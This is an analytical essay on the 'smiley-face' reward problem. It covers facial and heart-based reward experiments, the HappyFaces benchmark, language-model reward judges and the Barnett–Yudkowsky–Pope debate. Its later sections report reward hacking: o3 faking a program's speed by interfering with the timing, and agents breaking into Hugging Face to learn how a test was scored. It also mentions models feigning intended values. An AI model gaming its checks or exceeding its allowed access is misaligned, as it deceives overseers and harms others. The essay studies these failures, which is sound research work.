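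### A maze and a taxi

Once a system has learned to predict smiles, it can be rewarded for predicted smiles with nobody present. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, filmed five drivers as they explored a simulated maze for about 11 minutes each. A network learned to predict from the view of the maze how likely the driver was to be smiling. The researchers then combined this with a second network that had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. At each moment, the car chose the steering angle *a* with the highest value of

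**f(a) + γh(x, a)**

where *f* is the imitator's preference for that angle, *h* the predicted smile given the view *x*, and γ a weight, which they set to 6.

In 2,000 seconds of driving, the car with the smile reward crashed 27 times, compared with 38 for the imitator alone. It drove for 80 seconds between crashes instead of 53, and covered 1,059 square metres per run instead of 727. Zadok and colleagues take this as support for their idea that positive emotion drives curiosity. But the smile-reward car covered slightly less ground per second than the imitator (13.3 square metres to 13.8), so it covered more area per run only because it crashed later. The network may have learned little more than that drivers seldom smile when they are about to hit a wall. None of the four comparison policies used shuffled smile recordings, a control that would have helped to show how much the smiles mattered.

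The car sought views like those five people had seen when they smiled; it was not trying to please anyone. The researchers say they used smiles only as an outward sign of situations that go with positive feelings, but their design still illustrates what a frozen smile predictor rewards.

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used faces differently, as evidence of what people wanted. In its game, a bus on a grid earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched the bus perform badly. Their pay depended on its score, which gave them a reason to care, but the researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research. A network learned to estimate from a few moments of a viewer's face whether the bus had just scored +6, −1 or −5.

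The bus could then work out the value of each type of object by watching a new observer. Three types of object and three values allow six possible assignments, and the bus updated its belief in each one after every event:

**P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)**

Here *m* is an assignment of values, *q* the event and *x* the observer's reaction. Suppose the bus hits object A, and the observer's grimace gives a probability of 0.6 for −5, 0.3 for −1 and 0.1 for +6. It then hits object B, and a smile gives 0.7 for +6, 0.2 for −1 and 0.1 for −5. If all six assignments started out equally likely, the one that makes A a parked car, B a passenger and C a roadblock has a probability of about 52 per cent, and the next most likely has about 26 per cent.

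Even people found these faces hard to read. When six of the researchers tried to rank the objects from the recordings alone, only one did significantly better than chance. The network also beat chance. In live sessions with ten new observers, the bus outscored a random player in nine, and in seven it ended up favouring values that lead to the best play. A version of the network also helped to rank a robot arm's performances at sorting rubbish, a task it had not been trained on, though it had been trained on the same observers.

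This design avoids part of the problem with Hibbard's. The bus maximises points from objects, and a face only helps it decide which objects are worth points. It would gain nothing by making the observer smile, because a smile would not change how many points a passenger or a parked car is worth. The protection comes from the list of six assignments, which the designers wrote, and nobody can write such a list for everything that matters to people. Cui and colleagues also warn that people who know a machine is watching could fake reactions to manipulate it, and that companies could use the same technique to make their messages more persuasive.

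None of these experiments produced anything like a paralysed smile or a photograph taped over the lens. The machines had no means of doing either:

| System | What the machine could choose | Whose reactions could change what it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing model | The 128 numbers behind a sketch | Nobody's, once training had ended |
| Joke-telling robot | A type of joke, grimace or sound | The listener's |
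| Maze driver | One of five steering angles | Nobody's, once training had ended |
| Taxi game | Moves on a grid | The observer's |

Their good behaviour is therefore very weak evidence of how a machine with more options would behave. It does suggest that facial rewards can be useful, since faces carried enough information to improve three quite different kinds of behaviour.

### From faces to hearts

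Much of the recent research on faces has the narrower aim of detecting when a robot has made a mistake. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, explained that people teaching a robot usually have to press a button for "good job" or "bad job", but they also reveal a lot through their expressions and gestures. Those signals have proved difficult to interpret. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes a system that performed poorly at detecting a robot's misunderstandings from users' faces in real conversations. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) had more success with repeated errors, but did not test its models on people outside the training data.

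Even recording the faces can go wrong. For *Why the face?* (2025), 30 people wore a camera that filmed their faces while they watched videos of failures, such as a robot falling over at football. The researchers had to discard five participants' recordings, for reasons that included swinging earrings and a badly adjusted camera. *RFM-HRI* (2026) adds a dataset of reactions to a medical robot's failures, which may help because the setting is closer to one where mistakes matter.

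Other researchers have replaced the face with something easier to measure. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on decoded brain signals and reports results comparable to those from a detailed hand-written reward. *WildReward* (2026) uses the messages people send after a chatbot's answer. Its scoring instructions allow an unclear message, such as "Okay, next question," to count as good or bad depending on the quality of that answer, so part of the measured satisfaction is the scorer's opinion of the answer.

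*RLVER* (2025) replaces the person with a simulated user, a program that talks with a language model and keeps an emotion score between 0 and 100. The model's reward is the final score divided by 100. The paper presents this as a way to avoid reward hacking, because the score comes from a consistent procedure that people can interpret. That may well make cheating easier to notice, but the reward still depends on how well the simulated user resembles a real one, and a model could get the full reward without making anyone happier.

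The clearest unintended solution came from a system with real users, who tapped a heart instead of smiling. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked on Meta's chatbot, where users can leave a "Love" reaction on a message. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had trained on this reward, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. They then trained new versions with different weights on the predicted hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried them on users:

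| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages, so the 28 per cent increase amounts to 28 more in every 100,000. But the version with the highest weight lost 16 per cent on the helpfulness score. It also said goodbye when nobody was leaving. For example, it answered a string of gibberish with a warm farewell, then did the same when more gibberish followed.

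The habit came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. In those conversations, the user had got something worthwhile before the goodbye, but the chatbot learned to produce only the goodbye. Han and colleagues noticed the habit because it was easy to see. Lowering the weight removed the obvious repetition, although "bye" remained nearly three times as common as before. They also found that the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down proper refusals.

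I think the reward model partly worked, since the real hearts rose too, roughly as it had predicted. This is a small, well-documented case of a system getting more of a friendly human signal partly by copying what used to accompany it.

### Whether a smile shows happiness

All systems that read faces assume some link between expression and feeling, which psychologists have argued about since Darwin. The traditional view, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen began testing in the 1960s, is that people everywhere recognise the facial expressions of six emotions, including happiness. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* summarises studies that support this view, including one that found significant agreement across 27 countries.

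Such agreement shows that people attach similar words to similar faces. Hibbard's machine would work only if people also smiled when they were happy and didn't when they weren't. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of the evidence by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies substantially between cultures, situations, and even people in the same situation, and similar expressions can accompany different emotions.

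The review separates *reliability*, how consistently an emotion produces its expression, from *specificity*, how far the expression is confined to that emotion. A camera used to detect happiness needs both, as an invented example shows. A shop's staff are happy 30 per cent of the time, and smile in 60 per cent of their happy moments and 20 per cent of the others. Even if the camera detects every smile, only 56 per cent of those smiles occur in happy moments. If the manager orders everyone to smile and the rates rise to 95 and 90 per cent, that share falls to 31 per cent, barely above the 30 per cent of the time that staff are happy anyway. Rewarding smiles would have the same effect.

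*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. But the actors were performing, and real feelings can look different. Jaques and Cui both cite research by Hoque and Picard which found that many people smile when they are genuinely frustrated. This is a serious problem for a machine that treats a smile as praise.

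Emotion recognition may also vary more across cultures than the older studies suggest. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception, and suggests that people learn from their culture what facial movements mean.

Defenders of the traditional view can explain the variation. According to the account in *When You're Smiling*, each emotion has a typical set of facial movements, and people depart from it because of other processes, such as social rules about what to show, efforts to control their feelings, and culture. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the machine much. If a sad waiter smiles because his job requires it, the camera records a smile whichever theory is right.

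Some researchers think the face contains more information than a single label captures. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, link parts of an expression to particular judgements a person makes about events, and observers infer an emotion from those judgements. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, call for more attention to movement, context and the rest of the body. Hibbard did include voices and gestures, and more signals would probably help, but people can produce those signals without the feeling too.

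Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person. It also cites the imbalance of power between those who run the systems and the workers or students being watched. A machine that used office workers' facial expressions as its reward signal would probably be illegal in the EU, even if it treated them well.

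### A smiling face with the word "SAD"

None of this evidence settles whether a classifier has learned the expression its trainers meant. In 2022, Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a benchmark that isolates this question. In the labelled pictures, a printed word always matches the expression on the face. In later pictures, the two can conflict, so a smiling face may have "SAD" written on it. A classifier can get every labelled picture right by reading either the word or the face. If the trainers meant the face, a classifier that reads the word gets every conflicting picture wrong.

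An older dataset, Waterbirds, tests something similar with birds and backgrounds, but its training pictures include some water birds on land, so a learner can learn from the labels that the background is unreliable. The HappyFaces labels contain no such evidence, which makes the dataset a purer version of Yudkowsky's smiles-and-frowns example.

Armstrong's approach is to consider several possible rules instead of expecting one to be right. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as safely extending a concept, feature or goal defined in one context to a more general one. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* divides the work into two steps, first keeping all the extensions of the reward that are consistent with training and then picking a safe one.

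Keeping literally all of them is impossible, as the count of concepts for even a tiny camera showed. A practical method has to look for a few that differ in important ways. One simple version trains two classifiers, A and B, together and minimises

**L(A) + L(B) + λ × agreement(A, B)**

where *L* measures errors on the labelled pictures, agreement is the share of unlabelled pictures on which A and B give the same answer, and λ sets how much agreement counts against them. Suppose that 40 of 100 unlabelled pictures have conflicting words and faces. Two classifiers that both read the word agree on all 100. If one reads the word and the other the face, they agree on only 60, so training favours that pair. A person can then look at one conflicting picture and say which answer is correct.

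This requires very little work from people when the right rule is among the candidates, but finding good candidates is difficult. A high λ rewards disagreement for its own sake, so one classifier may adopt an absurd rule for pictures unlike the labelled ones. With a low λ, both may classify by the printed word.

The method also needs unlabelled pictures on which the candidates disagree, and a person who can tell which answer is right. Both are easy to find for a smiling face marked "SAD". But there are no molecular smiley faces to photograph yet, and nobody could correctly label tampering that no viewer can detect. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview about the approach, treats it as an open question whether concept extrapolation is possible.

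If nobody is available to answer, a machine could cautiously rate each plan by the lowest score any candidate rule gives it. Covering the galaxy with the word "HAPPY" would rate badly because it would score low on the rule about faces. But a person with a permanently wired smile, holding a card that reads "HAPPY", would satisfy both rules. Keeping several candidate rules protects against choosing the wrong one only if at least one of them gives the bad outcome a low score.

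## 2022 to 2026: models that have already learned what people mean

In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the machine learned about smiles only from labelled pictures. Developers now train a large model on an enormous quantity of human writing, often with images as well, before training it to behave in particular ways. The writing used in the first stage includes many descriptions of happy people, and very likely some of the essays about molecular smiley faces. If asked whether a galaxy full of these faces would make anybody happy, the model will normally answer no.

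The old argument assumed that the machine had no prior knowledge when it began learning from its trainers' labels, which is no longer true. The 2012 reply on relative simplicity had predicted this, since a learner that already has a description of people needs only a short addition to pick out the happy ones. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how much of the rest of the argument still holds.

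### How closely the categories agree

Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked AI models to pick the odd one out of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a car. Psychologists use the same task with people. The researchers used 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects to identify 66 qualities that accounted for the models' choices. Many of these qualities were easy to interpret, and the objects fell into groups much like those people form. But these were familiar objects that people often write about, and the 2008 argument was about things nobody has seen yet.

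Moral dilemmas are a harder test. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several language models with a sample of Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. In a follow-up, most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording. For example, a model might answer "no" to both "Should she report her friend?" and "Should she keep quiet?". The researchers attribute these biases mainly to the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, the stage that is supposed to put the model's knowledge to use. The tested models are now several generations old, so the size of the biases may have changed.

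Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, gives a reason to expect separately built models to form similar concepts. He argues that only a few learning methods work well and that developers apply them to much the same human text, so the minds they can build soon will occupy a very small part of the space of possible minds. He was answering a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky pictured that space as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner, an image Pope thinks is misleading. Pope cites one experiment in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks without retraining, and another that trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network with nearly 30 million.

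This is decent evidence that a model's categories come largely from its data rather than from quirks of its design. It is weaker evidence that the categories are right, because models that learn alike can make the same mistakes. In the earlier experiments on fooling images, averaging three different networks did not stop the search from finding nonsense that all three accepted.

### Faces that keep their noses

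Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay that human value is fragile: if a single component, such as boredom, were left out, the best possible future might become one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces could be called fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose is hardly a face, yet programs that learn from photographs do not leave out the nose. She showed eight computer-generated faces, not picked for quality, and all of them looked normal, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

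A person writing down human values from memory may leave out a whole component, such as boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. A system that learns from examples instead makes small errors throughout. Grace suspects that in 2009 writing values down seemed closer to how machines would be given them, and that people kept worrying about missing components after the method had changed. She adds that human values differ from person to person. If a machine's values fell within that range, a future shaped by them might be no worse than one shaped by another person's values.

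Grace gives two reasons the gap between a machine's values and human ones might be too large. The first is that training examples are finite, so the machine will learn the values imperfectly, though more data should help. The second is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. She thinks the gap could be very small if developers avoid the second problem, but that is a demanding condition, and she does not claim to know how likely they are to meet it.

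The analogy has another weakness. A generator learns how probable different images are and draws one at random according to those probabilities, whereas a machine rewarded for faces searches for the image with the highest score.

These procedures can give very different results. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are more than 10<sup>28</sup> sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails, so someone who tosses the coin 100 times will get roughly 60 heads and will in practice never get 100. A search for the most probable sequence will return 100 heads every time.

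The model of the coin in this example is correct, so the strange result comes entirely from seeking the maximum. A learned face score has the added problem of errors, which a search for high scores tends to find, as it did with networks that sorted ordinary photographs well. Normal-looking generated faces therefore show that a program can learn what faces look like, but they are little evidence of what the highest-scoring image would look like.

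Grace answers that a useful system need not maximise anything. She describes machines that push towards a goal in familiar circumstances without looking for new ways to reach it. A household robot, for example, could be built from a huge number of reflexes, each setting how it moves in one situation, and nothing in it would lead it to seek a strange new way of tidying the house. She argues that if strict maximisers cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will notice the smaller failures and prefer something milder. Employers, too, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Her argument is plausible for failures that harm the customer, but she concedes that the market will tolerate more failures that harm other people.

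A design called a *quantiliser* falls between drawing and maximising. It takes the plans that some trusted source would ordinarily produce, keeps the best-scoring 1 per cent, and picks one of those at random. However wrong the scores are, this can make any kind of disaster at most 100 times as likely as it was among the ordinary plans, so a disaster that occurs in one ordinary plan in a million would have a probability of at most one in 10,000. But the machine can do no better than a very good ordinary plan, and the guarantee is worthless if the source itself is dangerous.

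### Barnett's case that one problem has become easier

A year later, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, should revise their views in light of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His complaint was about what MIRI called the *value identification problem*, the problem of giving a machine an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. This falls between understanding people and caring about them.

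| What the designers have | What they can do with it | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that understands human values somewhere inside | Very little, since it may lie or stay silent | Access to its judgement |
| A function they can question about any outcome | Check a proposed outcome before anyone acts on it | A machine that pursues what the function approves |
| A machine that pursues what the function approves | Let it act | Assurance that the function is right in situations nobody has tried |

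Barnett argued that GPT-4 had brought designers close to the second row. Anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome was good, and its answers were nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He expected later models that also handle images to judge outcomes better. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anybody knew how to make a machine care.

He supported his reading of MIRI with its own publications. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then its director, used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. The fault is in the specification, because the broom pursues its objective faithfully. A year earlier, Soares had written that safely extracting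 preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model such things accurately. He considered making accurate predictions easy in theory and shaping preferences hard, and he saw this distinction as central to everything he had written. The complexity of human wishes mattered because it increased how much had to go right when someone put a goal into a machine.

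A commenter tried to state the disagreement in terms of information. If human values take a very long description, nobody will get them into a machine by luck. But the description may now be short, because a programmer could write a line of code that queries GPT about what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable account of his side. Another commenter replied that a line of code could also dial a random telephone number and put the question to whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem.

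The joke shows that a short pointer to human values is not enough, but it leaves out what is new about language models. A stranger on the telephone would know nothing about the machine's plans and would be far too slow to consult on every decision. One reader pointed out that a machine with a built-in language model could consult it at every step and give it the full context. Another noted that developers often start a reward model from a copy of a trained language model, so it begins with everything the language model has learned. This gives developers at least one working way to use that knowledge in a reward, but it doesn't establish that the system trained on the reward will end up pursuing what the reward model scores highly.

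Bensinger, whose 2013 essay had distinguished knowing what people want from caring about it, asked specifically how good language skills would help people control a superintelligence. One suggestion was to make systems reason in written sentences that people could read. He agreed that such research was worth doing but did not think it solved a major part of the problem. Barnett's footnotes quote a MIRI staff member acknowledging that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen such language ability so early. In 2013 Bensinger had expected designers to set the goal before any machine understood people, so the fact that the understanding came first counts in Barnett's favour.

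Vojtech Kovarik, a researcher who shared MIRI's reading, stated its position in a testable form. He wrote that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty was always to make powerful systems care *robustly*. Such systems would need to have no competing aims, extend the right aim to new situations instead of merely seeking approval, and keep it under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind somewhat if developers built a language model that users could not trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

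### Checking the 2008 text

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his essay about the device that resets time. He wrote that the essay was about how much a designer would have to get a superintelligence to want, and that people were misrepresenting it as a claim about what a superintelligence could not understand. He added that his main example was not an AI. Because he wrote the note 17 years after the essay, in the middle of an argument, it is not independent evidence of what he meant. But the essay does fit the note, since the device understands nothing and just acts on the function its user gives it.

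*Magical Categories* fits less well. Yudkowsky wrote there that the real problem was communication, meaning "transmitting category boundaries" such as that of "good", which no training data could fully mark out. He said that solving it would mean going beyond learning from human-labelled examples altogether. These passages are about how a machine acquires a concept, so it was fair to read them as saying that teaching a machine the concept would be very hard.

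However, the machine in that post was always going to use the concept as its goal, so if it learned the wrong category, it would have the wrong goal. Yudkowsky also did not deny that the mature machine would understand people, as his reply to Legg under the post shows.

Yudkowsky is right that he never predicted an ignorant superintelligence, and Barnett is right that the post treats conveying the category as a hard problem in itself. If a model trained on human text can supply a good approximation to "good" before anyone builds a superintelligence, part of what the post called the real problem has turned out easier than it suggests. How accurate the approximation must be depends on how strongly the machine will optimise for it. The post also mocks the idea of building a machine to maximise the output of a learned classifier for goodness, and Barnett mentions much the same arrangement as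 a hypothetical use for his function. He thinks the function is now far better than anything available in 2008. The reply is that a maximiser will still find the places where the function is wrong.

### Goals in words for a machine with a camera

Some researchers have already used a model's knowledge of words as the reward of a machine that acts. Rocamonde and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. They labelled no pictures and wrote no formula for any of these poses. For each task they supplied one sentence, and CLIP, the model that matches pictures with phrases, scored how well each view of the robot fitted it:

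**R = (i · g) / (‖i‖ ‖g‖)**

Here *i* is the list of numbers that CLIP computes from the image, and *g* is the list it computes from the sentence. *R* is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Changes in parts of an image that have nothing to do with the task, such as the lighting or background, can change the score. Rocamonde and colleagues reduced this effect by adding a second sentence that describes the ordinary state of affairs. If the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline is "a humanoid robot", the difference between them points towards kneeling, and the reward can give more weight to changes in that direction. Larger versions of CLIP worked better as reward models. The failures they found came from known weaknesses of such models, including poor spatial reasoning and trouble with unrealistic-looking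 scenes.

A later method, RL-VLM-F (2024), shows a more capable model two images and asks which better fits the task description. It then trains a reward model on the answers. Researchers used the same procedure in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, but with a human judge instead of an AI model.

Hibbard could have used either method in place of his labelled faces, and it would have answered part of the 2008 objection. The labelled items in Yudkowsky's example could not separate a smiling person from a smile shape, but designers can state the difference by writing "a living person who is smiling, not a drawing or a model". The judge will then apply distinctions it learned from many captions, including some the designers never thought about.

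Sensor tampering and the poor proxy remain problems, because a photograph over the lens or a person smiling on command still matches the sentence. Changing the sentence to "a person who is truly happy" doesn't help much, because the judge still sees only the picture. A record of the machine's actions would help only as long as the judge could understand it, and the same difficulty arose with the diamond in the SmartVault.

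Like the systems trained on real faces, these simulated robots had few options, so their good results put the judge under little pressure.

### Whether a rewarded machine seeks its reward

All this assumes that the machine will look for whatever earns the highest reward, which Pope denies. He uses Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of how hard it is to refute an alignment scheme conclusively. He doubts that the proposal would work, but argues that Yudkowsky's smiley-face objection does not clearly refute it. He says the objection is a substantial claim about where reinforcement learning eventually leads, and he believes that claim is false.

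On his account, a reward is a signal that strengthens whatever patterns of thought came just before it, rather than something the machine wants. A machine rewarded when people smile will become more inclined to think and act as it did on those occasions. How it turns out depends on the situations in which it was rewarded, what it was thinking at the time, and which other habits accompanied the rewarded ones. If it had been telling jokes and helping with the shopping, it might come to care about jokes and shopping, or about the people who smiled.

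Pope explains the human taste for ice cream in the same way. Evolution gave people circuits that respond to sugar and fat. Eating ice cream activates those circuits and makes a person more likely to seek it out again, but someone who has never eaten it does not crave it. He advises developers not to reward their systems for bad actions. He admits that this is hard to follow, because modern reward functions are often learned and developers do not know exactly what those functions reward.

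The argument implies that Hibbard's machine would learn to pursue smiley faces only after making some and being rewarded for it. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine which learns purely by trial and error would go straight from pleasing people to covering the galaxy with smiley faces. But Hibbard's machine was also meant to have a simulation model. If it scores simulated futures with its smile classifier and carries out the best one, it can choose the smiley faces without ever having made any. Which account applies depends on whether the classifier only shapes the machine's habits during training or also ranks its plans when it acts.

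Pope makes a similar argument about adversarial inputs. He is confident that some combination of pain, hunger and exhaustion would make any person, however decent, behave badly. Nobody concludes from this that all people have bad values, because people try to avoid being tortured. He thinks a machine could likewise avoid situations that would corrupt its judgement, and that this would be much easier than making its judgement perfect. However, the machine would have to recognise those situations as corrupting. A machine that plans for a high score has an incentive to seek them out, because exploiting an error in the scoring can raise its score.

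### Exploiting a test and disowning it afterwards

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, describes models that got high marks on programming tasks by exploiting the test. OpenAI's model o3, asked to make a program run faster, interfered with the timing so that the program only seemed fast. When METR then asked o3 whether this was in line with the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. Telling the model beforehand to use methods the user would approve of made little difference, and on one task o3 still exploited the test in most attempts.

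This is the separation of knowing from doing that Bensinger described in 2013, in a real system. A better grasp of what users mean would not have helped, because o3 could already tell that its solution was not what they meant. However, o3 gave its answers after it had finished the work, so they don't show whether it used that judgement while doing it.

The result fits both Pope's account and Yudkowsky's. Developers train such models on large numbers of programming problems and reward them for passing tests. If some exploits earned that reward, Pope's account predicts that the model would learn a habit of exploiting tests, without necessarily wanting high scores for their own sake. He would suggest that developers stop rewarding the exploits, which they must first notice. Yudkowsky's argument predicts that a capable system will find ways to satisfy a test without serving its purpose, as o3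 did here.

Most of the time, models do what people ask. On METR's larger and more varied set of tasks, o3 exploited the test in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent on a smaller set of research problems where it could usually see how the scoring worked. Barnett based much of his case on GPT-4's ordinary behaviour, because it generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said. Pope observed that the vast majority of ChatGPT conversations stayed within OpenAI's limits, and that when one did not, the user had usually tried to get past them. Heylighen attributes this good behaviour to language models having no drives of their own and taking their goals from the user's request. His explanation fits ordinary conversation better than it fits o3, which could interpret the request correctly but did something else.

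By 2026 such exploits were affecting measurements of what models could do. In June METR reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under three ways of counting cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust. If, for example, a model solved 50 out of 100 tasks honestly, cheated on 20 and failed 30, its success rate would be 70 per cent if cheating counted as success, 50 per cent if it counted as failure, and 62.5 per cent if those attempts were left out. In August METR concluded that OpenAI agents which had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security test in July seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

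These systems are closer to the perfect smile detector of 2008, where the category is correct but the machine's success is still worth nothing to the people who set the task. None of them mistook a passed test for a finished job the way a classifier might mistake a smiley face for a person.

### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their current position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, summarizes the thesis as the claim that the leading AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than people at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train for good behaviour but cannot control which preferences develop behind it, so even a perfect reward would not guarantee that a machine wanted what it had been rewarded for. Their argument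 therefore no longer depends on a badly chosen classifier. The failure they describe is closer to that of the game-playing agents that ran past the coin than to that of Hibbard's machine, which gets exactly the reward its makers specified.

In the podcast interview that Pope answered, Yudkowsky gave an altered version of the smiley-face example. He said, as a wild guess, that a model trained very hard to predict people might like tiny objects that meet its definition of a human but are much easier to predict, among other things. Pope replied that language models make predictions but don't have prediction as a goal. He argued that the human brain is also under strong pressure to predict what the eyes will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make prediction easier. He added that models told they could influence their future training texts did not simply choose the most predictable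 ones. After readers objected, Pope conceded that some people may dislike unpredictable surroundings and that he had overstated the point.

Yudkowsky often compares training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who use contraception. Pope thinks the comparison fails because evolution works on the genome, which only sets up a learning process. Each person's brain then learns its values from the world it grows up in. Modern people learned their values in modern surroundings, so they aren't an example of learners who went astray when their surroundings changed. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, acts directly on the part of the system that holds the learned values. This weakens evolution as evidence about machines, but it doesn't affect the experiments in which gradient descent itself produced agents with the wrong goal.

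Barnett returned to the subject with two co-founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers theory and parables instead of the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have an obvious interest in whether the book is right, but their complaint is fair because the title is so confident.

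The right kind of evidence may be hard to get. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a model would have to contain to test the argument for it. One premise of that argument is that concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" rest on abstractions that are difficult to tie to fundamental physics, so any attempt to specify them will be imperfect. A simulation in which the machine has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" cannot test that premise, because the meanings of those words are built in. The simulated world must also let the machine take apart nearly anything in it, contain something that stands for human extinction, and give the machine some way round its restrictions. For a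 rigorous answer, experts would have to find a strategy for that world and prove that it was close to the best. Kovarik and colleagues note that each requirement makes the model more complicated, and that a model which met them all might be too complicated for anyone to solve. Building a very powerful machine to test the hypothesis would itself risk human extinction, if the risk is real.
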